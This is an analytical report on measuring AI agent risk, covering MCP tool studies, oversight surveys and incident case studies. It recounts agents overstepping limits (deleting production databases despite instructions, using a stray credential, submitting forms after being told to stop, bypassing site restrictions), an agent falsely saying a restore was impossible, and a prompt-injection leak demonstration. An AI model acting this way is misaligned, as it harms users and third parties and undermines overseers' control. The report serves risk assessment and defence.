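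The largest count is Stein's study of public MCP tools, which covers November 2024 to February 2026. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mentioned "MCP server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark), then added servers from a registry called Smithery. This produced 73,338 candidates, of which 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools remained after Stein removed duplicates, unrelated code and servers with no clearly described tools.

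A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action. Human validators agreed with its labels 81% of the time. The model relied on the developers' descriptions, so it could mislabel a tool with undeclared abilities.

| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of use | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of use among servers from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
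| New servers built with AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

Software work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most of the growth in action tools came from general-purpose ones that control a browser or a whole computer.

The figure for AI help comes from traces that coding agents leave in a project's first month, such as a line crediting Claude Code as co-author. It is probably too low, because some developers leave no trace. It also isn't evidence that agents are giving themselves new abilities, since a developer may have asked for each server. Stein warns that if agents start to write their own tools as they need them, counting published tools will stop being useful.

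### Why a download is not a call

"Use" in this study means downloads from NPM and PyPI, two sites that distribute software packages. Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download records. Each download records an installation, which can lead to any number of calls, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Downloads in a month | Calls in a month |
|---|---|---|
| A company installs a server once, and its agent uses it constantly | 1 | 50,000 |
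| A test system reinstalls a server every night and never calls it | 30 | 0 |
| An agent connects to a server that a supplier hosts | 0 | 50,000 |

Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has five tools that read and 15 that act, each installation adds 15 to the action total, even if the agent only reads. Thirteen servers account for 79% of downloads from NPM, so a few popular browser-control servers could explain much of the rise from 27% to 65%. The rise is good evidence that developers install more tools that can act, but weaker evidence that agents act more often. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

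The study includes no private tools, such as a shop's refund tool or a bank's connection to its own customer database, because these normally aren't published on GitHub. It therefore sets a lower bound on what agents can do, and its mix of tools probably leans towards those software developers want.

### Occupations as a measure of stakes

Stein estimated how much was at stake by matching each tool to a work task in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and then to an occupation. In the database's survey, workers report how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Stein classed occupations that score 50–75 out of 100 as medium-stakes and those above 75 as high-stakes.

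Most action tools belonged to medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with more high-stakes action tools than expected.

This method rates the occupation, which can be a poor guide to the risk of the tool. Medicine is high-stakes work, but the medical tools Stein found did tasks such as processing images and could not authorise prescriptions. A tool that can delete a production database might be rated medium-stakes because systems administrators use it. In a risk map, these ratings can't replace an organisation's own estimate of the greatest possible loss.

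### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to showing what agents do because it uses data from actual tool calls. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 calls from customers who build on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Another measure was reversibility, and 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

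People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to spot. Anthropic treats its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified involvement where there was none. Some of the calls may also have been tests or simulations.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls by Anthropic's customers, compared with 90% of MCP downloads. Those customers may differ from MCP users in general, but the gap suggests that downloads exaggerate software engineering's share of deployments. Even half may be too high, because coding agents make many calls per task.

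Anthropic can see more of how people use Claude Code, its own coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening, and argues against rules that require approval for every action.

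That is a reasonable way to supervise code, which people can test before they release it. It works less well for a payment or an email, because an interruption may come too late. If a risk map lists user approval as a limit, it should also record whether users can switch approval off.

The study measures cost exposure only indirectly, through the time an agent works before it stops. The typical Claude Code turn took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, giving spending more time to build up unnoticed.

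### What suppliers document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents. Their findings touch on all four surfaces:

| Surface | What the Index records |
|---|---|
| Tool access | 20 agents support MCP; 9 have a documented sandbox or similar isolation |
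| Cost exposure | 12 have no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a rate limit |
| Spread across tenants | Nearly all depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a faulty model update could reach many products |
| Delegation | 6, all business platforms, support Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents |

Twenty of the agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that can run autonomously have none, and some business platforms can only stop all their agents at once.

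A control may exist even if the public documents don't mention it. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. A customer drawing up a risk map will face the same gaps and will often have to ask the supplier. Controls can also depend on the customer's own settings. HubSpot's agents, for example, require approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without it.

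### Scans of MCP servers

Scans provide more direct evidence about credentials because researchers contact the servers directly. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) found 12,520 reachable MCP services on April 28 and more than 21,000 by May 6. Censys started collecting this data only on April 24, so much of the increase probably came from finding servers that already existed.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, checked what 7,973 live servers required before they would accept a tool call:

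| Requirement | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 41% |
| A fixed key | 2,312 | 29% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30% |

Most of the sampled open servers were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer-records system, and anyone who could connect could query over 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

The researchers also examined 119 of the servers with OAuth and found at least one security flaw in each. The sample was not random, because they had to leave out some servers, including those behind strict company controls. Of the 119, 81 connected to another service on the user's behalf. A server for the note-taking service Notion, for instance, holds a second credential for the user's Notion account. Authority can therefore be handed off again after the last agent in a chain, and the risk map should include that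 hand-off.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a smaller scan in July, in which 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth. Some of these may have required a fixed key instead, so they were not necessarily all open. Between two scans three days apart, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared. Many public servers are evidently short-lived experiments, so the share without access controls is a poor estimate of the share of business systems at risk.

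Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* reports that 88% of servers require credentials, which seems to contradict these scans. Astrix probably counted the credentials a server needs to do its work, such as a key to the database behind it, while the scans tested what an outsider needs to use the server. A server can hold a powerful key and still accept requests from anyone, which makes it a confused deputy. A risk map should therefore record both the credentials a server holds and those it requires from its users.

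### What managers say they can see

Surveys cover private deployments that registries and scans miss, but they record what respondents believe about those deployments. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

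If everyone answered both questions, at least 35% of respondents (385 people) claimed the first without the second. Those answers are compatible, since a company may know that its agent uses the customer database but lack a record of each change the agent made, which it would need after an incident.

The sponsor appears to be Illumio, a security company whose vice-president is the only expert quoted. Illumio sells software that restricts connections between systems, so it benefits if customers decide that agents need outside limits. The article supports that conclusion with a survey in which a quarter of respondents chose defining an agent's permitted actions as a main control, the lowest share for any control ranked. But respondents could name only two main controls, so some who left it out may still use it.

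Other surveys give very different impressions of visibility. ITWeb's *As agentic AI adoption accelerates, Rubrik warns of growing security gaps* covers a survey by Rubrik, a data security company, and Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) covers one by Trellix, another security company. The Cloud Security Alliance also ran a survey.

| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
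|---|---|---|
| Illumio | They have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | They have high confidence in their visibility into agents | 68% |
| Illumio | They can see and audit every action | 49% |
| Rubrik | They have full visibility into the agents they run | 23% |
| Trellix | They lack sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools | 63% |

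The surveys differ in both samples and wording, and "full visibility" is a much stronger claim than "visibility". Respondents' confidence is also weak evidence of what they can actually see. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about, though some may have found them because their monitoring had improved.

Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), another vendor's survey, found a similar gap for permissions. While 94% of respondents were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% gave agents least-privilege access, and 34% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it attempted an action.

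These are all self-reports, and a security chief may not know about an agent that another department set up. A better test would be to pick one agent action at random and time how long the organisation takes to show who requested it, which credential the agent used and what changed.

### Spending limits, delegation depth and shared tenants

None of these studies shows how many organisations have a hard spending cap, how high those caps are, or how often agents reach them. Stein counted the payment servers that could move money, but spending limits are usually set in the payment accounts behind them. Model providers could publish the share of business accounts with a hard cap without identifying any customer.

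How deeply deployed agents delegate is also largely unknown. Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session, so it cannot reconstruct the chain of agents behind them. It can link requests within Claude Code and could publish typical depths and fan-outs there, though coding agents may delegate differently from support agents. The Index counts agents that support A2A and so could pass work to other agents, but the count doesn't measure how often they do or how long the chains become.

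Sharing between tenants is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. A scan can find a server's address, but not how many customers' data its credentials can access. Surveys of companies that use agents don't help much either, because their suppliers hold that information. Suppliers have little reason to publish the number, since a high one would worry customers and attract attackers, but a customer can ask for it before signing a contract.

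## What reported incidents show

Incident reports give some evidence of what has gone wrong with agents, while counts of tools and surveys of managers show only what agents could do. Each report traces how a permission led to an actual failure. Most come from someone with an interest in how the incident is described, such as the customer who lost data or the company whose system failed, so it matters who vouches for each fact.

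### PocketOS: one call deletes a database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the customer's side.

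The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. This erased the production database and the backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

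Crane had created the credential to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete stored data. Railway carried out the request immediately, without asking for confirmation. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, so when customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

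Railway's account comes from an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found a credential on the user's machine, that it opened the whole account, and that the deletion ran at once. The two sides differ on the following points:

| | Crane, about 30 hours after the deletion | Abdelwahab, some days later |
|---|---|---|
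| The data | Three months of records lost | All recovered |
| The backups | Deleted with the volume | Only looked deleted; Railway also keeps off-site copies |
| Narrower credentials | Did not exist | Existed, but Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice clear |

The data has since been recovered, as Tom's Hardware also reports, so Crane's post is out of date on that point. But the deletion still caused disruption that weekend, and 30 hours after it Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. A risk map that counts a backup as a limit on the damage should therefore record who can restore it and how long that takes.

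The disagreement about credentials is partly about what "narrower" means. Railway offered credentials for a single workspace or project, and a project credential could be restricted to one environment. These options limit where a credential works, but Crane also wanted to limit what it can do. Abdelwahab describes such detailed permissions only for outside applications that connect through OAuth. PocketOS's web domains presumably belonged to its production environment. If so, even a credential restricted to that environment might have been able to delete the production database.

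Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question, and a plausible explanation need not match what produced the command. It is clearer that the written rules failed. By Crane's account, Cursor's and PocketOS's instructions both prohibited running destructive commands without a request, and the agent ran one anyway.

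Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours and lets customers undo them during that time. Its dashboard already worked this way, but the interface the agent used did not. The delay applies regardless of which agent sends the request or how well the model follows instructions. Because Crane reacted in ten minutes, it would have reduced a weekend of emergency work to a short interruption.

The gap existed before the agent incident. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replies that deletions through this interface are immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't indicate whether an agent was involved, and a script or an engineer could have sent the same command.

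### Replit: an agent that already had access

A similar deletion took place in July 2025 on Replit, a platform for building software with an agent. In *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, the developer danilchenko counts it among four deletions of production data in ten months. The customer, software investor Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. By his account, the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies, and then told him that a restore was impossible. He tried one and got the data back.

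Replit's platform gave the agent access to the live database, so the agent didn't have to search for a credential. Removing forgotten keys from files would have prevented the PocketOS deletion but not this one. The freeze was just an instruction that no software enforced. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their production ones.

### Asana: a missing check on whose data it was

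Data can also cross between customers even when every agent does what its user wants. On May 1, 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server so that customers could query their Asana data from AI applications. On June 4, it discovered that the server could show users information from other organisations.

UpGuard, a security company, reports that the bug was apparently part of the original release, which means it took 34 days to find. Asana took the server offline and corrected the code, then notified customers on June 16. Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, Lyons reported in The Register. The best available explanation comes from an outside expert, Lee Neely, who attributes the leak to incomplete access control in a comment for SANS's security newsletter *NewsBites* (2025). Users could open only the types of data their permissions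 covered, but they could open other customers' data of those types as well as their own.

Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers. The data at risk included tasks, comments and uploaded files. According to UpGuard, Asana notified every customer with a user who had used the MCP server, so the estimate may count all the customers that had tried the feature, and probably not just those whose data someone else saw.

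The bug didn't delete anything, so Asana had nothing to restore, but it could not make people forget what they had read. Copies of that text could also remain after the fix. Neely advised customers to check their AI-generated summaries for text that seemed to belong to another organisation.

### Salesloft Drift: one supplier, hundreds of credentials

In the Salesloft Drift breach, which began on August 8, 2025, thieves used stolen credentials to copy records from companies' accounts at Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. Drift, a sales chatbot that companies put on their websites, held the credentials so that it could pass on the details of potential buyers. Google's threat researchers said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

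Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the credentials on August 20, twelve days after the first known theft. That stopped further copying but couldn't retrieve the records already stolen. Some of those records contained passwords and keys for other services, which the customers then had to replace.

The stolen credentials worked without the chatbot, so the thieves didn't need to trick it. The identity company Okta, however, reported that the thieves tried to use its credential and failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This control is attractive for customers of such a supplier because it works even after the supplier has lost the credential.

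The Asana incident was an ordinary software bug and the Drift incident an ordinary credential theft. An agent's choices played no part in either, so a better-behaved model would have made no difference. Both are relevant to agent risk because organisations connect agents to their data through MCP servers and stored credentials like the ones involved.

### Anthropic's tests and the false police tip

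An agent's failures can also affect people with no connection to its owner. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies.

The best-documented case is a false tip about a murder. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a page from a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page hadn't described a suspect.

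The model needed no credential because anyone can use the form. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's instructions to the model, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions covers only the actions its writer thought of. Software that blocked every submission outside a test site would have stopped the tip even if nobody had foreseen it.

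Anthropic and the police agree on most of the facts. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and notified the police nine days later. The police, who hadn't known about the tip until then, called the delay "unacceptable". They found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police saw no sign of a breach of their systems.

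Based on the record of the run, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police object that an AI system presented invented information as if it came from a person who knew something about a homicide. Both can be right, since the tip would have misled a detective who read it even if the model was only producing sample content.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". The White House was much harsher, referring to "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic's description fits the outcome of the police tip, but that outcome depended on a spam filter Anthropic didn't control. The police haven't explained why the tip went to spam. A risk map should state the loss that would follow if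 another organisation's safeguard failed.

In a separate test, Anthropic asked Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of each form. The model submitted several anyway because it expected one more confirmation page. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, which retells an Ars Technica report, confuses the two tests by presenting the tip as a breach of the instruction to stop. The tip calls for adding a missing rule, whereas submitting forms despite an instruction calls for a safeguard stronger than a rule. UA.News also relays a New York Times report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which did not process them.

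Other models worked around restrictions. Search Engine Journal describes one that accessed paid public data with credentials that a website gives to every visitor, and several that used link-shortening services to avoid a length limit in their web tool. Anthropic calls working around an obstacle instead of stopping "persistence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The PocketOS agent acted similarly when it had a credential problem and looked for another key.

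Anthropic has switched off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. Around the time of the false tip, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access during a security test to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The five cases compared

| Incident | Tool and credential | Missing limit | Who was affected | Time to notice | What was recovered | Did an agent's choice cause it? |
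|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Command line; a credential for the whole Railway account | A delay before deletion; a narrower credential | PocketOS and its rental firms | Under 10 minutes | The database | Yes |
| Replit | The platform's own access to the live database | Separate test and production databases | One customer and its users | Soon; exact time unclear | The database | Yes |
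| Asana | MCP server; each user's own login | A check on which customer owned the data | About 1,000 customers, by Asana's estimate | 34 days | Nothing to restore | No |
| Salesloft Drift | Stored credentials for customers' Salesforce accounts | Short-lived credentials that work only from approved addresses | More than 700 organisations, potentially | 12 days | Copied records remain with the thieves | No |
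| Philadelphia tip | Live web pages; no credential | A block on submitting real forms | The police | 72 days | Nothing to restore | Yes |

How long companies took to notice incidents varies too much to be explained by the quality of their security staff. After a deletion, something stops working and people complain, whereas a leak or false statement causes no such disruption. An undo period helps only if it is longer than the time to notice. Railway's 48 hours would have been more than enough for PocketOS, but the same delay on outgoing forms would not have stopped the police tip, which went unnoticed for 36 times as long. Limits on messages and disclosures therefore have to apply before the agent acts.

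The tip is also hard to record as a number of affected tenants, because no Anthropic customer was affected and the entry would be zero. A map for an agent that can write to strangers needs a separate line for people outside the company, with a limit on how many of them the agent can contact.

In most of these cases, the receiving system had little reason to refuse the request. Railway got a valid credential, Asana's users were logged in, and the police form was open to everyone. Abdelwahab writes that Railway treated the agent's deletion exactly as it would have treated an automated script's. A company therefore can't assume that an outside service will recognise an agent's mistake.

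### Runaway bills and long chains of agents

None of these five cases involved a runaway bill. Crane mentions a $57,000 incident involving another Cursor user, but that was also a deletion. The spending figures given earlier, such as the $200 rise in one developer's Gemini charges in 20 minutes, are anecdotes from individual customers. They make it plausible that costs can climb quickly, but they don't establish why, because a loop, a stolen key and a sudden rise in legitimate use can all produce the same total.

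A well-documented case would match the provider's itemised bill to the agent's log and show which spending cap was missing or failed. Companies have little reason to publish this evidence. If the provider cancels the charge, the customer has no further reason to complain, and if the customer pays, the loss may look like an ordinary overrun in the cloud budget.

None of the five failures depended on a deep chain of sub-agents. The Drift incident came closest to a delegation failure, because customers had given their authority to a supplier and couldn't see how it stored the credentials. But that incident involved a single hand-off between companies and no sub-agents.

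A failure in a long chain of delegation would also be hard to recognise from outside. Suppose the Cursor agent had delegated the staging task to a sub-agent, which had delegated it again. Railway would have received the same command with the same credential, and Crane might still have blamed "the agent" in the post. Only the logs inside Cursor could show where the task changed from repairing a credential to deleting a volume.

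### Why the number of reports is not a rate

To become a public report, a failure has to happen, someone has to notice it, and someone has to publish it:

public reports = runs × failure rate × share noticed × share published

Only the left-hand side is visible. Very different worlds can produce the same number, as these invented figures show:

| Runs | Failures per million runs | Share noticed | Share published | Public reports |
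|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 50% | 1% | 5 |
| 1 billion | 50 | 10% | 0.1% | 5 |

Failures are 50 times as common in the second row. A rise in reports from one year to the next is just as ambiguous, because it could come from more agents, worse agents, better monitoring or more interest from journalists.

Even a company with full logs has trouble producing a meaningful rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including logs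 from sub-agents, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000. Four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included a huge number of runs that weren't security tests and may never have accessed the internet. Neither rate applies to a company's support agent. The security tests asked models to attack computer systems, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

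The search also shows how much the findings depend on what people look for. Anthropic reported the search on September 9 and discovered the false police tip 19 days later. A search for break-ins could easily miss a completed web form.

### What incident databases add and leave out

Public databases collect reports in one place, but they also repeat errors from their sources. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" but doesn't mention the recovery. The outage figure is doubtful too. In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long Railway had gone without answering, and by then the rental firms were already working again from the old backup. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* includes the recovery and describes the deletion as reported, not confirmed. Using the OECD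 entry to estimate the cost of such incidents would give too high a figure.

Incidents are also hard to classify. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* mentions a breach at Meta that an engineer caused by following an agent's advice, and attributes it to human error. That is fair, but the agent's advice contributed to the breach, and a database of agents' actions might omit the incident. Conversely, a list of AI incidents can include Asana's bug only because the faulty program was an MCP server.

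### Which surfaces the reports probably miss

Destructive tool access is probably the best reported of the four surfaces. A deleted database interrupts a business, its cause is often easy to trace, and a founder with angry customers has a reason to speak publicly. Many incidents probably still go unreported. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that many more are unfolding quietly. Check Point sells security products, so it benefits if people believe this. The claim is still plausible, because a company that restores its data quickly has little reason to publicise the loss.

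Leaks between customers are more likely than large bills to go unnoticed. The customer whose data has leaked usually sees nothing, and the customer who receives it may not realise that it belongs to someone else. But once a supplier finds a leak, contracts and privacy laws often require it to notify people, so large leaks are more likely to become public than large bills.

Overspending and delegation failures are probably the most under-reported problems. An agent can overspend and still finish its task correctly, as happened in most of the experiments with hostile tools, without harming anyone outside the company. The public may see only the last step of a delegation failure, such as a wrong refund or a deleted file. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that either spending or delegation is safe.

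Harm to outsiders can also go unreported, because the people affected may not know an agent was involved. If Anthropic hadn't searched its own records and contacted the police, the tip would have remained another piece of spam. In October 2026, the White House told AI companies that notifying affected parties and fixing security incidents was "not optional", according to Khaleej Times. If companies comply, such reports may increase even if agents' behaviour improves.

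A single incident report is useful even without data on how often such incidents happen, because an organisation can test its own risk map against it. After the PocketOS incident, a company could take an afternoon to search every file its coding agent can read for credentials and check what each credential could be used to delete.

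## A risk map for one customer-support agent

A support agent involves all four risk surfaces. It reads messages from strangers, opens customers' records, pays refunds and hands research to other agents. The company in this example and all its figures are invented.

Suppose the company sells booking software to 400 gyms, each of which is a tenant. Gym staff and members send the company 2,000 support tickets a day. Its agent reads each ticket, looks up customer records, refunds payments of up to $200 and emails a reply. For each ticket, the agent also starts three sub-agents, which search the web for help pages and known faults. One credential opens the records of all 400 gyms, and the sub-agents get every credential and tool the agent has.

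### The first map

The owner of each entry is the person who is responsible for it and approves changes to it. The letters mark the three ingredients of a data leak: text from outsiders (A), private data (B) and a way to send data out (C).

| Tool | Credential | Greatest effect | Reversible? | Limit | Enforcer | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets (**A**) | Helpdesk key | A stranger's text steers the agent | No | None | Nobody | Support manager |
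| Query customer records (**B**) | One key for all 400 gyms | Discloses every gym's records | No | "Look up only the gym on the ticket" | The prompt | Database administrator |
| Refund a payment | Payment key | Pays out again and again | Rarely | $200 per refund | Payment service | Finance manager |
| Send email (**C**) | Company mail account | Sends records to anyone | No | None | Nobody | Support manager |
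| Start sub-agents | Copies of all the others | Any number of agents with full authority | An operator can stop them but not undo their actions | "Start three" | The prompt | Nobody |
| Browse the web, through sub-agents (**A**, **C**) | None needed | Obeys a hostile page; sends records out in a web address | No | None | Nobody | Nobody |
| Use the model | Model provider's key | Runs up the bill | No | None | Nobody | Engineering manager |

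Software enforces a limit in only one of the seven rows, the $200 maximum per refund. Two other rows have limits that are written only in the prompt, and the remaining four have none.

The first agent has all three ingredients for a leak through tickets, records and email. Each sub-agent also has all three, and it doesn't need email because its web tool can send records out. Every ticket therefore involves four agents that could each leak the records of 400 gyms.

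A 2025 demonstration by a team at General Analysis used a similar arrangement. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) describes how the team imagined a developer asking the coding tool Cursor to list the latest customer-written support tickets. Cursor's credential bypassed the database's rules about who can read which rows. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) explains that instructions planted in the ticket text directed private data into a text field the attacker could see, so the data leaked through the database without any email. If the gym company's agent could post replies on tickets, removing its email tool wouldn't prevent a leak.

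### What the first design exposes

| Failure | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds go unnoticed for three hours | 60 an hour × 3 hours × $200 | $36,000 |
| 100 tickets get stuck for ten hours | 100 tickets × 4 agents × 10 hours × $5 an hour | $20,000 |
| An attacker gets the agent to use its shared credential | Every gym | 400 tenants |

Both dollar figures depend on how soon someone notices, so neither is a maximum. If the refunds began at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, they would cost $756,000. The map should record the daily refund exposure as "no limit" and give the $36,000 as an example. The figure of 400 tenants is a maximum, since the company has no others, but it understates the harm to individuals, because a full leak would expose 600,000 people at 1,500 members per gym.

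### How the surfaces multiply

The map gives each surface its own row or column, but one failure can involve several of them, and their sizes then multiply. The $20,000 assumes that sub-agents don't start sub-agents of their own. Nothing stops them, because they have the tool for it. If each agent starts three more, the cost of the same 100 stuck tickets grows with delegation depth:

| Depth | Agents per ticket | Cost over ten hours |
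|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $5,000 |
| 1 | 4 | $20,000 |
| 2 | 13 | $65,000 |
| 3 | 40 | $200,000 |

Prompt injection can also do more harm when an agent has more authority. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points out in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that an injection with limited impact in a tightly sandboxed agent could cause data theft in one with broad file access and stored credentials.

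For the gym company, a rough formula is

gyms exposed per day = tickets × web pages read per ticket × chance that a page takes over the agent × gyms within the agent's reach

Suppose each sub-agent reads five pages per ticket, and one page in a million contains an injection that works. The result is 2,000 × 15 × 1/1,000,000 × 400 = 12 gyms a day on average. Here is how it changes with the design:

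| Design | Successful injections per day | Gyms within reach | Gyms exposed per day, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 0.03 | 400 | 12 |
| One sub-agent instead of three | 0.01 | 400 | 4 |
| A credential for one gym | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Both changes | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

Cutting the number of sub-agents to one reduces the average threefold, and narrowing the credential reduces it 400-fold. Doing both reduces it 1,200-fold. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so completely removing one ingredient of a leak can be enough to prevent it.

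The average of 12 comes from about 97 days in 100 when nothing happens and three when an attacker can reach all 400 gyms. The formula also leaves out injections that arrive in tickets, which an attacker can send as often as they like.

Spending and tenants interact too, since one gym's stuck tickets could use up a monthly cap shared by all 400.

### Why an average score hides the shared credential

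Many organisations would give each surface a score and average the results. Here are invented scores from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk) for three agents:

| Agent | Tool access | Cost exposure | Spread across tenants | Delegation | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 5 |
| Same agent with every fix except a narrower credential | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.25 | 5 |
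| Another company's agent, which serves one tenant | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

The agent in the second row looks safest of the three when judged by its average, but one successful injection could still expose every gym. A manager whose target was an average below 2.5 could meet it without changing the credential.

Grids that combine a frequency rating with a severity rating have related problems. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows that they can give very different risks the same rating and rank a smaller risk above a larger one. They can do worse than random choice when the frequent risks are mild and the rare ones severe. This agent's risks fit that pattern, since tickets might get stuck every month while a full leak may never happen. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) acknowledges that these grids are simple to use and popular when data is scarce.

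OWASP has a more elaborate scoring system for agents, called AIVSS. It starts with a standard severity score for a vulnerability, from 0 to 10, and raises it according to ten features of the agent. Each feature scores 0, 0.5 or 1:

increase = (10 − severity score) × (sum of the ten features / 10) × threat multiplier

With the default threat multiplier of 0.97, raising one feature from 0 to 1 adds only 3 × 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.29 points for a vulnerability with a severity score of 7. The feature that mentions tenants, "dynamic identity", scores 1 if the agent can "cross tenant boundaries dynamically" and 0 if it uses a fixed service account. The gym company's credential is a fixed account with access to every tenant's records, so an assessor could reasonably score this feature 0. The severity score and the feature for powerful tools would reflect some of the danger, but neither depends on the number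 of tenants.

OWASP also reduces a score by up to a third for strong, validated safeguards, so a 9.0 could fall to 6.0. It calls the one-third figure provisional. A reduction of that size can't represent a change from 400 tenants to one, though an assessor could rescore the features after a redesign. OWASP warns against averaging scores across findings because the difference between 5 and 6 isn't equivalent to the difference between 9 and 10.

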